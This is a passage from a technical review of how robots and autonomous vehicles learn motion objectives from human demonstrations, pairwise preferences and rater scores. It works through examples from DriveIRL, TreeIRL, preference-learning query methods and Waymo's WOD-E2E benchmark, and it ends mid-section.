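A fixed weighted sum of costs may be the wrong model of how people move. In *Toward Global Intent Inference for Human Motion by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues (2026) fitted seven cost terms to recordings of 15 people reaching for a bar, and let the weights change during the movement. The weight on joint acceleration was high at the start and end of the reach and lower in the middle. With separate weights for each person and starting posture, the average error in joint angle was 9.6 degrees,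 compared with 15.4 degrees in earlier work with fixed weights.

They also fitted one set of changing weights for everybody and report 27% lower error than the earlier work. But the errors they list for the five starting postures average about 12.5 degrees, which would make the reduction closer to 20%. The earlier work also used a different fitting method, so the changing weights may not account for all the improvement. Still, a robot arm that predicts a co-worker's reach from fixed weights would probably make larger errors than necessary.

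### Learning driving styles

Markus Kuderer, Shilpa Gulati and Wolfram Burgard applied the method to real motorway driving in *Learning Driving Styles for Autonomous Vehicles from Demonstration* (2015). They wanted customers to set a car's style by driving it, so that engineers wouldn't have to tune acceleration, following distance and lane-change speed by hand. The expected features are hard to compute because a car can follow infinitely many trajectories, so they approximated them with the features of the lowest-cost trajectory. The fitted cost functions reproduced the differing styles of real drivers.

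A cost function that fits one driver on one type of road may not describe driving in general. In *Analyzing the Suitability of Cost Functions for Explaining and Imitating Human Driving Behavior based on Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Naumann, Sun and colleagues reviewed the cost functions in use, set out conditions that demonstrations must meet, and fitted weights to human trajectories in three driving scenarios to study how the suitable functions differ. The conditions matter because some recordings contain no evidence about a particular preference. For example, a recording of a driver stuck behind a lorry at 60 km/h reveals little about how fast they would like to go.

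A model can also fail outside the setting in which researchers built it. *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (2021) replicated an earlier car controller's driver model, which was based on inverse reinforcement learning, and compared its manoeuvres and safety margins with those of drivers in real traffic. The model did not generalise to the real data. The paper tested only one model and did not measure how that model's errors would affect a controller, but the result is a reason to check a fitted objective on traffic from somewhere else before using it.

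### Scoring candidates in city traffic

DriveIRL, the planner that drove on the Las Vegas Strip in 2022, compared only the candidate trajectories that its generator produced, so it did not have to consider an infinite set. Phan-Minh and colleagues trained its scoring function on 182,032 driving scenes of 11 seconds each, about 556 hours. They removed scenes with lane changes because they mainly wanted the planner to learn how to follow other traffic. The scoring function has about 88,700 parameters instead of a few weights, but the probability of each candidate is still proportional to the exponential of its score.

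In training, the "demonstrated" trajectory was the generated candidate closest to what the human driver did. Using the driver's recorded trajectory instead lowered the comfort score in simulation from 0.840 to 0.553. Phan-Minh and colleagues explain that the recorded trajectory doesn't come from the generator, so the planner never has one quite like it to choose from on the road.

They compared DriveIRL with the Intelligent Driver Model, a hand-written formula for following the car ahead.

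| Driver | Safety | Comfort | Distance from the human | Collision figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveIRL with safety filter | 0.930 | 0.815 | 2.20 | 0.001 |
| DriveIRL without filter | 0.916 | 0.830 | 2.35 | 0.003 |
| Hand-written formula | 0.891 | 0.898 | 4.48 | 0.005 |
| Human | 1.000 | 0.984 | 0 | 0 |

DriveIRL stayed much closer to the human and scored better on safety, but the formula gave a more comfortable ride, even though DriveIRL had learned from a comfortable driver. Comfort is only a rough measure in this simulation, because the car jumps exactly onto each planned position, which can exaggerate jerk.

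On the Strip, the car without its filter drove itself for 8.8 of 11 miles, and the operator took over twice for undesired behaviour. With the filter, it drove itself for 6.9 of 8.5 miles, and the operator took over only where the test rules required it. This is weak evidence for the filter, because at the unfiltered rate the car would still have about a one in five chance of driving 6.9 miles without a takeover for undesired behaviour.

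The same company, Motional, later changed how it generates candidates. Tomov, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *TreeIRL* that most of DriveIRL's candidates accelerated or braked too much for the situation. Sometimes all of them were unsuitable, so no scoring function could have picked a good one. TreeIRL generates candidates with *Monte Carlo tree search*, which simulates sequences of actions and spends more effort on the ones that have turned out well so far. A scoring function trained on 1,360 hours of human driving then picks the most human-like candidate.

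Tomov and colleagues also changed how they match candidates to the human's trajectory, so that earlier moments count more. A driver waiting at a red light may pull away three seconds into a recording because the light turned green. The planner couldn't have known at the start that the light would change, so training it to match the later part would teach it to guess when lights will change.

The developers tested the planner in simulation and over more than 500 miles in the Las Vegas area, and report that it had the best overall balance of safety, progress, comfort and human-likeness among the planners they compared. These are their results for their own planner, which handles only lane following and car following. The search is mainly responsible for safety and progress, while the function learned from demonstrations mainly refines comfort.

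Small projects can use the same approach with far less data. *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* (2026) fitted weights for small vehicles that travel in pairs, using 900 sampled moments from ten pairs of drivers. The average log-probability of the human's choice was −3.346 with fitted weights, −3.786 with equal weights and −4.774 for a random pick. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probabilities are 3.5%, 2.3% and 0.8%. Using sensible features with equal weights therefore accounted for more of the improvement over a random pick than fitting the weights did.

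Several of the fitted weights worked poorly when the planner ran, so the final planner uses different values for them. Each sample covered a single decision, so the fit could not account for problems that build up over many decisions, such as the two vehicles swapping sides or spinning in place.

### Few demonstrations come near a collision

Careful drivers rarely come close to crashing, so their recordings contain little evidence about how bad a crash is. Inverse reinforcement learning still gets some evidence from the trajectories the driver rejected, many of which would have ended in a collision. This evidence shows that a planner should penalize collisions more than ordinary driving, but not how much more.

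Suppose each of 1,000 recordings offers one safe trajectory and one that crashes, and the driver always takes the safe one. If the crashing trajectory's total penalty is 10 units higher, the model gives it a probability of about 1 in 22,000 in each recording. If the difference is 20 units, the probability is about 1 in 485 million. Both models fit the 1,000 safe choices almost perfectly, but the smaller penalty would let a planner accept a higher risk of collision to save time. An engineer therefore can't rely on the fitted penalty without checking it.

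The gap affects harmless situations too. The drivers in the study of paired vehicles nearly always moved at cruising speed, but the planner has to start from rest and slow for obstacles. Without low-speed examples, the fitted objective would not have penalized standing still, so a quarter of the samples were taken from moments when the speed was below 0.6 m/s.

One remedy is to create situations that the drivers never got into. Phan-Minh and colleagues shifted the car's starting position in training, typically by about 1.2 m along the road and 0.8 m across it, so that the scoring function could learn to recover from errors. Each shifted start still needed a correct answer, which they took from the nearest human trajectory. Without the shifts, the safety score fell from 0.925 to 0.850 and the tailgating figure rose from 0.015 to 0.055. Roughly doubling the shifts did not help further. *A Review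 of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025) describes similar work that adds synthetic data to widen the range of situations.

The candidate trajectory nearest to the human's can be unsafe even if the human drove safely. If a driver brakes just hard enough to stop behind a van, the nearest candidate might brake slightly less and hit it. Phan-Minh and colleagues removed possibly unsafe candidates before picking the one to imitate. When they kept those candidates in, the collision figure rose from 0.001 to 0.036.

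Another remedy is to add the missing evidence about collisions directly, as *Beyond Waypoint Regression* does with a ranking term. Abouelazm and colleagues tested different versions of the term's margin, which sets how much worse each of 512 sampled trajectories must score than the human's. They used recorded drives from nuScenes and 465 drives recorded in Germany that their network had never trained on.

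| Margin depends on | Collision rate, nuScenes | Collision rate, Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the human | 0.20% | 1.71% |
| Collisions and leaving the road | 0.11% | 1.48% |
| All of these | 0.07% | 0.68% |

Using distance alone resulted in the most collisions, as the parked-van problem would suggest. But removing distance also made the planner worse, so the demonstrations contribute something to safety beyond what a collision check provides.

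On the German drives, Alpamayo 1.5, a much larger driving model, stayed closer to the human trajectory than this planner, averaging 1.48 m away against 2.31 m. However, it had a slightly higher collision rate, 0.87% against 0.68%. The learned costs transferred less well than the planner's collision rate might suggest. The probability that an unsafe candidate received a higher cost than a safe one fell from 86% on nuScenes to 63% on the German drives, compared with 50% for guessing. All of these tests were scored open-loop, so the planner's closed-loop safety remains unknown.

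Demonstrations from skilled drivers are also expensive. In *Test-Driven Inverse Reinforcement Learning Using Scenario-Based Testing*, Fischer, Werling and colleagues propose deriving the cost function from scenario tests, which engineers already use to validate driving behaviour. A test can cover a near-collision that nobody would want to demonstrate. The hard part is then writing the tests, because the objective omits any hazard they don't cover, just as an objective learned from demonstrations omits any hazard the drivers didn't encounter.

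### Drivers' habits and passengers' wishes

Drivers also make mistakes, and *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) describes imperfect experts as a central concern for inverse reinforcement learning. The maximum-entropy model handles occasional lapses by giving them a low probability, but it can't distinguish a mistake that most drivers share from a preference. Many drivers in the traffic that Bogdoll and colleagues analysed followed more closely than the three-second rule allows, and a model fitted to that traffic would treat short gaps as preferred. A planner fitted to typical driving at stop signs might also learn the rolling stops that Tesla had to disable.

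If all the demonstrators follow other cars too closely, collecting more recordings from them won't correct the habit, because the new recordings contain it too. A hard constraint on following distance can prevent the planner from copying it.

The planner in *Inverse Learning for Human-Adaptive Motion Planning* (Menner, Berntorp and colleagues, 2019) treats lane position, speed, comfort and following distance as requirements that a driver meets only approximately, and learns how much deviation each driver tolerates. It then uses the learned values to choose among trajectories that already satisfy its fixed collision-avoidance requirements.

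Four people drove a simulated oval track with a target speed of 50 km/h, for 15 minutes alone and 15 minutes among slower cars. The values fitted to each driver differed, which supports fitting each person separately, although four drivers are too few to show how much people vary in general. One driver had trained as a professional test driver and tried to use the car's full performance. Menner and colleagues estimate the comfort settings from each driver's largest accelerations, so this driver's planner would allow much harder cornering.

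The same person might not enjoy that cornering as a passenger, since Basu and colleagues' participants preferred a more defensive style than their own. A driver chooses when to turn and can brace for it, but a passenger often can't. An objective fitted to the accelerations people accept while driving could therefore underestimate how much the same accelerations bother them as passengers.

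## What can comparisons between trajectories teach?

A passenger who has never driven can still say which of two rides they preferred. *Preference learning* infers an objective from such choices, so nobody has to demonstrate the motion they want. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues proposed it in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2017) for motions that are hard to demonstrate, such as an aggressive driving manoeuvre or the movement of a robot arm with many joints. They also point out that people find it hard to put a number on how good a trajectory is; choosing between two is easier.

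### From a choice to a weight

The method repeats four steps:

1. Show the person two trajectories, A and B.
2. Record which one they choose.
3. Work out how probable that choice would be under each candidate objective.
4. Raise the belief in objectives that made the choice probable, and lower the belief in the others.

The third step usually relies on a logistic formula. If $J$ is the cost under a candidate objective, the probability of choosing B is

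$$P(\text{B over A}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,[J(A) - J(B)]}}$$

The probability that the person picks B is one half when the two costs are equal, and it approaches 1 as A's cost rises above B's. This is the maximum-entropy formula from inverse reinforcement learning, applied to two trajectories, with one extra number, $\beta$, that describes how consistent the person's answers are. When $\beta$ is zero they choose at random, and when it is very large they nearly always pick the trajectory with the lower cost.

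Take the delivery robot passing a person in the corridor, and suppose its engineer thinks the right weight on closeness is either 0.1 or 2.6, with equal probability. Trajectory A passes at 0.3 m and B at 1.2 m. With $\beta = 2$ and the costs in metres of path, the formula gives:

| Weight | Cost of A (0.3 m) | Cost of B (1.2 m) | Probability of choosing B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.07 | 10.29 | 0.39 |
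| 2.6 | 11.44 | 10.52 | 0.86 |

The person chooses B. By Bayes' rule, the belief in 2.6 becomes

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.86}{0.5 \times 0.86 + 0.5 \times 0.39} \approx 0.69$$

If the person chooses B again, the belief rises to about 0.83. If they had chosen A the first time, it would have dropped to about 0.18.

The figure of 0.83 is too high if the same person answered the same question twice, because the calculation treats the two answers as independent. Someone who misjudged the gap on the first showing will probably misjudge it again, so the second answer adds less evidence than an independent one would.

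### How consistent are the answers?

The value of $\beta$ determines how far a single answer moves the belief:

| $\beta$ | Chance of choosing B if the weight is 0.1 | If it is 2.6 | Belief in 2.6 after one choice of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

If an engineer sets $\beta$ too high, one careless answer will determine the learned objective. If $\beta$ is too low, the person has to answer more questions than necessary.

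The right $\beta$ also depends on the units of the cost. If path length were measured in centimetres instead of metres, $\beta$ would have to be 100 times smaller to give the same probabilities. Doubling every weight and halving $\beta$ also leaves the probabilities unchanged, so choices can't determine both the weights and $\beta$ unless something fixes the scale. In the corridor, the scale is fixed because path length always has a weight of 1. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, suggest learning $\beta$ along with the weights, and Park and Collins (2026), in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, do this for simulated users of assistive robots. Both use one value of $\beta$ for every question a person answers, although a real passenger might be very consistent about clearance and quite erratic about jerk.

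### Updating a whole range of weights

An engineer rarely has just two weights in mind. One option is to keep a probability distribution over all possible weights and update it in the same way. Another is to adjust a single set of weights so that the recorded choices become more probable. If the person chose B, the gradient for weight $w_i$ is

$$\frac{\partial \log P}{\partial w_i} = \beta\,(1 - P)\,\big[c_i(A) - c_i(B)\big]$$

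where $P$ is the probability that the current weights gave to the choice. Starting from a closeness weight of 0.5, the probability of choosing B is 0.48. The closeness term is 0.55 for A and 0.09 for B, so the gradient is about 0.48, and a full step raises the weight to 0.98. An answer the model already expected has a $P$ near 1 and hardly moves the weight at all.

If the person chooses B every time, updates keep raising the weight without limit, as they did with a single demonstration. Engineers usually add a small penalty on large weights to prevent this.

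More answers to the same question wouldn't help much. The two passes score equally when the weight is 0.58, so choosing B suggests that the weight is above 0.58 but gives little evidence of whether it is 2.6 or 10. To distinguish between those values, the engineer could compare a pass at 1.2 m with one at 1.73 m, which score equally at a weight of about 5.

No comparison shows that either trajectory is acceptable. Someone who prefers 0.4 m to 0.3 m may dislike both.

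### Which question to ask next

People get tired and bored of answering questions, so much of the research is about learning from fewer of them. Sadigh and colleagues choose questions by *volume removal*. They treat each possible set of weights as a point in a space and pick the pair of trajectories for which a person's answer should eliminate the most probability from that space. Their algorithm constructs both trajectories itself and ensures that the car could physically drive them. In simulated driving, it converged on the right reward faster than methods that chose questions without this criterion or did not construct their own trajectories, and they then tested it with people.

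Bıyık and colleagues found a fault in the criterion. For a question with two options, the expected volume removed is

$$1 - \bar{P}_A^2 - \bar{P}_B^2$$

where $\bar{P}_A$ and $\bar{P}_B$ are the probabilities of the two answers, averaged over the current beliefs. In the corridor these are 0.37 and 0.63, so the question removes 0.47. Now suppose the robot shows the same 0.3 m pass twice. Each answer has a probability of 0.5 and the question removes 0.50, the most that any question with two options can. The criterion therefore prefers a question from which nobody could learn anything. Bıyık and colleagues conclude that volume removal works in practice only because the search usually gets stuck before it finds this best-scoring question.

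Nearly identical options are also hard to compare. Their example is a household robot that could move at anything from 0 to 10 m/s. Splitting that range in half means asking whether someone would prefer 4.9 or 5.1 m/s, which people can't tell apart.

Their alternative is *information gain*:

$$I = H(\text{answer}) - \mathbb{E}_w\big[H(\text{answer} \mid w)\big]$$

Here $H$ is entropy, which is 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certain outcome. The first term is how unpredictable the answer is under the current beliefs. The second is how unpredictable it would remain if the weights were known, which is high when the person finds the options hard to tell apart. Showing the same pass twice gives 1 − 1 = 0 bits. Comparing a pass at 0.3 m with one at 1.2 m gives 0.95 − 0.77 = 0.18 bits. A full bit would settle which of the two weights was right.

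Bıyık and colleagues tested this with 15 participants who answered questions about a simulated car and a simulated robot that tosses objects into baskets, and 12 who answered questions about a real Fetch robot reaching among obstacles. Each answered 30 questions in random order, half chosen by each method, without knowing which method had chosen each question. Participants rated the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks ($p < 0.005$). In the two simulated tasks, they also said significantly less often that they couldn't tell the options in these questions apart.

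At the end of those two tasks, participants compared the best trajectory under each learned reward and significantly preferred the one from information gain ($p < 0.05$). This preference matters more than the ratings, because easy questions are only useful if they lead to a better motion. However, participants had ranked the features by importance before they began, to encourage them to be consistent. People who hadn't thought about this beforehand might give noisier answers.

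### When to stop asking

Bıyık and colleagues also derived a rule for when the robot should stop asking questions. If each question carries a penalty, such as for the time it takes to answer, the robot should stop when no available question is expected to yield more information than its penalty. In the corridor, if the person keeps choosing the wider pass, the same question is expected to yield 0.18 bits the first time, 0.16 the second and 0.11 the third. With a penalty of 0.15 bits and no other question to ask, the robot would stop after two answers.

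The rule is optimal if the demand on people's patience is given in bits, but someone has to decide how many seconds of a passenger's attention one bit is worth, which is another weight to tune. Bıyık and colleagues tested the rule only on simulated users.

### Questions about motions instead of weights

Information gain measures how much an answer reveals about the weights, but people care about the motion. On the 10 m trip, closeness weights of 0.02 and 0.1 both leave the robot at the 0.3 m limit, so a question that distinguishes between them would not change its motion in that corridor.

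Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, therefore choose questions by how bad a mistake would be. Suppose the robot settles on weights $w_P$, whose best path is $P$, when the person's real weights are $w_Q$. The *regret* is

$$r(w_P, w_Q) = \frac{c(P, w_Q)}{c^*(w_Q)}$$

which is the cost of path $P$ under the real weights, divided by the lowest cost possible under them. If the robot settled on 0.1 and the right weight was 2.6, it would pass at 0.3 m, and the regret would be 11.44/10.52, or about 1.09. The opposite mistake gives 1.02. For 0.02 and 0.1 the regret is exactly 1 both ways. The method looks for two sets of weights that both still fit the answers and have the largest combined regret, then shows the best path for each.

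Wilde and colleagues compared maximum regret with information gain in 200 runs of ten questions on each of three tasks. On a simple driving task with four features, the two methods performed about equally well. On a second task with more features, maximum regret brought three quarters of the runs close to the ideal path by the eighth question. With information gain, the path's cost in a typical run was still about 5% too high after ten. On the last task, a mobile robot with 19 weights, maximum regret found the best path in nearly all runs after five questions. With information gain, the path's cost was still about 15% too high on average after eight.

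The questions were also easier, at least for simulated users. On the simple driving task, the chance of a correct answer was 0.94 with maximum regret and 0.84 with information gain.

Weights that produce a suitable path in one scene may not do so in the next. On a 40 m trip, the weight of 0.02 still leaves the robot at 0.3 m, but the weight of 0.1 moves it out to 0.60 m, so the difference between the weights, which was harmless in the short corridor, now matters. Wilde and colleagues tested how well errors in one scene predicted errors in others. On the simple driving task, the extra cost of the learned path in training correlated at 0.92 with the extra cost in new scenes, while the error in the weights correlated at only 0.28. On the mobile robot, neither measure predicted the extra cost in new scenes, because the robot's weights applied to particular areas of the building and a new route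 crossed different areas.

All of these results come from simulated users who follow the logistic formula. Their preferences were drawn at random, and some were absurd, such as a preference for not following the road. Wilde and colleagues say a study with real users should come next.

Information gain can also produce questions in which both trajectories are plainly bad. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (Katz, Maleki and colleagues, 2021) shows one in which the car either crashes repeatedly into another vehicle or leaves the road and starts to reverse. The answer would reveal something about collisions and lanes, but hardly anything about how that person likes to be driven. Katz and colleagues instead chose two sets of weights that were both plausible but clearly different, and showed the best trajectory for each, much as Wilde and colleagues do.

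### Learning a missing cost term

Weights can only balance the terms that the engineer wrote down. According to Katz and colleagues, the participants in Sadigh and colleagues' study ended up with similar reward functions, whose best trajectories were almost indistinguishable. People may want much the same thing, or four hand-written features may be too few to express how they differ.

To find out, Katz and colleagues added a fifth feature, which a small neural network learned from each person's choices. The network's inputs are the car's sideways position, heading, speed and distance from the other car, and its output is one number. Fifteen licensed drivers each answered 100 questions chosen for them and then 75 standard test questions. The researchers used the first 70 of each driver's 100 answers to train the network and the other 30 to choose which of 40 training runs to keep.

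The extra feature improved predictions on the test questions for 14 of the 15 drivers, by between 2% and 21%. The exception was the driver whose choices the hand-written features already predicted best.

One driver's learned feature scored highest when the car was just to the left of the other vehicle, which Katz and colleagues read as a wish to keep up with traffic. It scored being ahead of that vehicle and behind it equally because the network received only the distance between the cars and could not tell ahead from behind, though the equal scores look like a preference. When Katz and colleagues added an input that distinguished the two, the feature scored being ahead higher. So a learned feature, like a hand-written one, misses whatever its inputs leave out, and the omission is harder to notice in a learned feature.

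With the extra feature, the best trajectories also varied more from driver to driver. Katz and colleagues count this as evidence of better personalisation, but they did not ask drivers whether they preferred their own trajectory to someone else's. The gains on the test questions are better evidence, because a network with about 600 parameters and 70 answers to learn from could produce variety by chance.

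### "About equal", rankings and reasons

Forcing a choice between two similar rides produces a random answer that the model then treats as a preference. Bıyık and colleagues therefore allow "about equal" as a third answer. They add a number $\delta$, the smallest difference a person notices, and replace the logistic formula with

$$P(B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,\delta - \beta[J(A) - J(B)]}}, \qquad P(\text{equal}) = (e^{2\delta} - 1)\,P(A)\,P(B)$$

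with $P(A)$ obtained by swapping A and B. Setting $\delta$ to zero brings back the original formula.

With $\delta = 1$, an answer of "about equal" in the corridor lowers the belief in a weight of 2.6 from 0.50 to 0.35, because someone with that weight would probably have noticed the difference. A definite choice of the wider pass raises the belief to 0.79, compared with 0.69 without the "about equal" option, because the person could have declined to choose. In simulations, the option reduced the number of wrong answers. Bıyık and colleagues' human participants didn't have it, so it is less clear how people would use it. Some might answer "about equal" to get through the questions faster.

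A person can also pick the best of several trajectories. *APReL* (2021), which describes a software library for these methods, credits this extension of volume removal to Palan and colleagues. Another option is to rank all the trajectories. The usual model treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which the person picks the best of all the options, then the best of those left. Suppose the person ranks a pass at 1.2 m first, 1.73 m second and 0.3 m last. This ranking raises the belief in 2.6 from 0.50 to about 0.84, slightly more than two separate choices of 1.2 m over 0.3 m would. However, the person has to keep three rides in mind, which is easy with clips on a screen but hard in a car.

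Asking people why they prefer a trajectory also helps. If two trajectories differ in both clearance and speed, the choice alone doesn't show which one decided it. In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018), participants compared trajectories and also said which feature mattered. They preferred the robot trained this way to one trained on comparisons alone, and had a better experience training it.

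### Tuning a planner from its rides

All the methods so far assume that the engineer can compute each trajectory's features and knows how they enter the cost. *Preferential Bayesian optimisation* assumes less. It treats a passenger's liking for a ride as an unknown function $g(\theta)$ of the planner's settings $\theta$ and estimates that function directly from choices between rides. It does this with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that assumes similar settings are liked similarly and gives an estimate of $g(\theta)$, with its uncertainty, at every setting.

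Theiner, Hirt and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Prior Knowledge in Preferential Learning of Individualized Autonomous Vehicle Driving Styles*, applied this to a model predictive controller. Its objective is travel time plus five weighted comfort terms: squared acceleration, braking, sideways acceleration, and jerk in each direction. Their formula for a choice is a close relative of the logistic one:

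$$P(\theta_a \text{ over } \theta_b) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{g(\theta_a) - g(\theta_b)}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and a larger $\sigma$ means less consistent answers. The next two settings to try are the pair for which the better ride has the highest expected liking. This differs from information gain, which would happily propose a dreadful ride if the answer were informative.

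Even so, Theiner and colleagues found that tuning more than three settings took an impractical number of rides, some of them very uncomfortable. They therefore started the model with comparisons based on recorded driving. Skilled drivers had driven 22 laps of a 2.4 km test track in five styles, some comfortable and some quick. A program scored planner settings by how closely the resulting laps matched four of those styles, and added the 243 most clear-cut comparisons to the model before the first question. These comparisons have a larger $\sigma$ than the passenger's own answers, so the model gives them less weight.

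The head start made a big difference in simulation. In the run reported in detail, the standard method needed about 60 comparisons to reach the quality that the informed method had at its first comparison. At two laps per comparison, that would be 288 km of driving. The standard method also tried excessive speeds and needlessly slow corners, which the informed method mostly avoided.

However, the experiment simulated the passenger with a formula that preferred laps resembling the fifth recorded style, driven on the same track by the same group of drivers. A head start based on the group's other four styles was likely to suit the fifth. It might suit a real passenger less well, because passengers don't always want to be driven the way people drive. The experiment doesn't show how many answers a real passenger would have to give to correct an unsuitable head start.

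The limits on tyre grip and road position are hard constraints, which is reassuring for safety because the passenger adjusts only the trade-off between speed and comfort within them.

### Learning the controller's objective directly

Krupa, El Hasnaouy and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the MPC objective function from human preferences*, treat the problem as ordinary classification, predicting which of two trajectories the person will choose. They train a function that scores each trajectory separately, and put the difference between the scores into the logistic formula. The controller can minimise that function as its objective, still subject to its hard constraints. A typical classifier couldn't serve as an objective, because it would take both trajectories together and output a probability, without scoring either one separately.

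They tested it on three masses joined by springs, using a hidden quadratic cost to make the choices. In the table, a cost of 1 is what the controller achieves using the hidden cost itself.

| Comparisons in training | Choices predicted correctly | Average cost of the motion |
|---|---|---|
| None (random objective) | 82.6% | 1.83 |
| 20 | 92.0% | 1.36 |
| 60 | 94.8% | 1.11 |
| 100 | 95.0% | 1.23 |
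| 400 | 99.4% | 1.04 |
| 1,000 | 99.8% | 1.01 |

A random objective predicted more than 80% of choices, yet its motions scored 83% higher than the best achievable, where lower is better. The objective learned from 100 comparisons predicted choices slightly better than the one learned from 60 but produced worse motions. An engineer who has learned an objective from comparisons should therefore check the motions it produces as well as its accuracy. Most pairs are easy to predict, but an optimiser selects the trajectories with the lowest scores, where a small error can matter most.

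The test was also favourable because the chooser never made a mistake and the learned function had the same quadratic form as the hidden cost, neither of which would be true with a passenger.

### Choosing from a video and choosing from the seat

Researchers usually collect comparisons on a screen because it is cheap and safe, but viewers, such as Helou and colleagues' crowd, can't feel the braking. Suppose two rides differ only in their braking, at 1 and 3 m/s², and look the same on video. Viewers will choose the gentler ride about half the time. Under the logistic formula, an even split implies equal cost, whether viewers don't mind the harder braking or can't detect it, so the weight on braking comes out near zero. In the car, perhaps nine passengers in ten would choose the gentler ride, which with $\beta = 2$ implies a cost difference of 1.1.

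Viewers can also misread what they see. In *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024), ten people answered 150 questions about a simulated car. Two accepted some collisions. The first preferred hitting the other car to leaving the road. The second mistook some collisions for near misses and accepted them to keep up speed. An objective fitted to the second person's answers would penalize contact too lightly because of how the animation looked.

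The view can also give people information they might lack inside the car. An overhead animation shows the exact gap between the car and a cyclist, which a passenger on the far side might never see.

Theiner and colleagues want passengers to give their answers while the car is driving them. Passengers can then feel the forces of the ride, but they have to compare it with their memory of the last one, and on a public road the traffic will have changed in between. Collecting answers this way also takes time. Park and Collins argue that each setting of an assistive robot has to be tried on the user, because the same setting affects different bodies differently. They reduce the number of trials by comparing each new setting with the one before it, so every trial after the first yields an answer. At the two minutes per comparison they assume, 200 comparisons would still take 400 minutes, and the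 user's responses may change as they get used to the machine.

Neither Bıyık and colleagues nor Katz and colleagues had people compare the same pairs of trajectories both on a screen and in a moving car. That experiment would show directly which weights carry over from the screen to the car. It would be easy to run on a test track for ordinary braking and cornering but unethical for near-collisions, so the choices that bear most on safety will have to come from screens and simulators.

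## Do human ratings improve learned driving models?

Unlike a comparison, a rating can show whether a trajectory is acceptable at all. In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) present 4,021 Waymo recordings of rare and difficult events, including a flock of birds, a falling scooter and cyclists losing control. Each recording lasts 20 seconds and has video from eight cameras. They searched Waymo's driving logs for these events using hand-written rules and a language model, and people then checked the results. In one set of logs covering 6.4 million miles, about 0.03% of the driving passed both steps.

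Xu and colleagues wanted human ratings because rule-based scores work badly in these scenes. Time to collision is hard to measure for a flock of birds, and a rule against leaving the road penalises a car that swerves onto the verge to avoid a crash.

### How raters mark a trajectory

Waymo split the recordings into 2,037 for training, 479 for validation and 1,505 for testing. It published the validation ratings but keeps the test ratings hidden.

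To produce the ratings, a labeller first picks a *critical moment*, when the event is visible and the car has begun to respond. A prediction model generates up to 64 five-second trajectories from that moment, and software narrows them to a varied group, usually fewer than 12. Raters then choose three. At least one must be good driving, and the other two should handle the scene differently and may be worse. Each trajectory starts with 10 points, and raters deduct points for faults on five criteria:

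| Criterion | Typical fault | Deduction |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Collision or near miss | 2 |
| Legality | Breaking a traffic law | 2 |
| Reaction time | Responding too late | 2 |
| Braking necessity | Needless or sudden braking | 1 |
| Efficiency | Hesitation or a needless lane change | 1 |

The deductions add up, and raters may take off more when several faults occur together. Xu and colleagues treat 6 as the lowest score for a safe and feasible trajectory, but a trajectory that causes a near miss and breaks a traffic law also scores 6 unless raters take off more than the standard deductions. A trajectory with only a near miss scores 8, the same as one with needless braking and hesitation.

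### From three ratings to one score

A new plan will rarely match a rated trajectory exactly, so the *Rater Feedback Score* gives credit for coming close. It compares positions at three and five seconds. If a rated trajectory has a rating of $s$, the plan earns

$$s \times 0.1^{\max(m-1,\,0)}, \qquad m = \max\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{along}}}{L_{\text{along}}},\; \frac{\Delta_{\text{side}}}{L_{\text{side}}}\right)$$

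Here $\Delta_{\text{along}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{side}}$ are the plan's distances from the rated trajectory, along the road and to the side, and $L_{\text{along}}$ and $L_{\text{side}}$ are the limits within which it earns the full rating. If the rated trajectory starts at 11 m/s (40 km/h) or more, the limits are:

| Time | Along the road | To the side |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 4.0 m | 1.0 m |
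| 5 seconds | 7.2 m | 1.8 m |

The limits shrink at lower speeds, to half these values below 1.4 m/s. At each of the two times, only the plan's highest result from the three rated trajectories counts. The final score is the mean of these two results, with a minimum of 4.

For example, suppose the car is travelling at 11 m/s, and at three seconds its plan is 1.2 m to the side of a trajectory rated 8. The limit is 1.0 m, so $m$ is 1.2 and the plan scores $8 \times 0.1^{0.2}$, or about 5.05. If the plan is within both limits at five seconds, it scores the full 8 there. The mean is about 6.5, unless another rated trajectory gives a higher result.

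The score falls quickly outside the limits. A plan at 1.3 times the limit keeps half the rating, and one at twice the limit keeps a tenth. At walking pace, where the three-second limit is 0.5 m, the same 1.2 m error would score about 0.3.

Later papers don't all describe the formula the same way. *NTR* (2026), which tests a planner on this dataset, uses the rating of the closest trajectory instead of the highest result. If a plan is within the limits of two trajectories rated 6 and 9 but closer to the one rated 6, it scores 9 under Xu and colleagues' version and 6 under *NTR*'s. A team that trains on the score should check which version its code uses.

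### What the score adds to distance

Across 19 models submitted to Waymo's leaderboard, closeness to the recorded drive correlated only mildly with the rater score. WayNet was among the closest to the recordings, with an average error of 2.8 m, but its rater score was much lower than most. HMVLM was further from the recordings than many models but ranked near the top on rater score. Some correlation is unavoidable, because both measures depend on closeness to particular trajectories and a recorded drive will often resemble a highly rated one.

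*Poutine* (Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the recorded drives themselves average only 8.13 on the validation set. Some of these drives, which come from both people and automated cars, may be poor. A good drive can also lose points if none of the three rated trajectories is near it.

To validate the score, Xu and colleagues changed a baseline model in three steps that they expected to improve it. They trained it on the rare events, gave it more cameras and let it generate several plans per scene. As they expected, its score rose with each step, from 7.14 to 7.22, 7.30 and finally 7.39. The experiment did not test whether people prefer the plans of the higher-scoring model.

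### Poutine and AutoVLA

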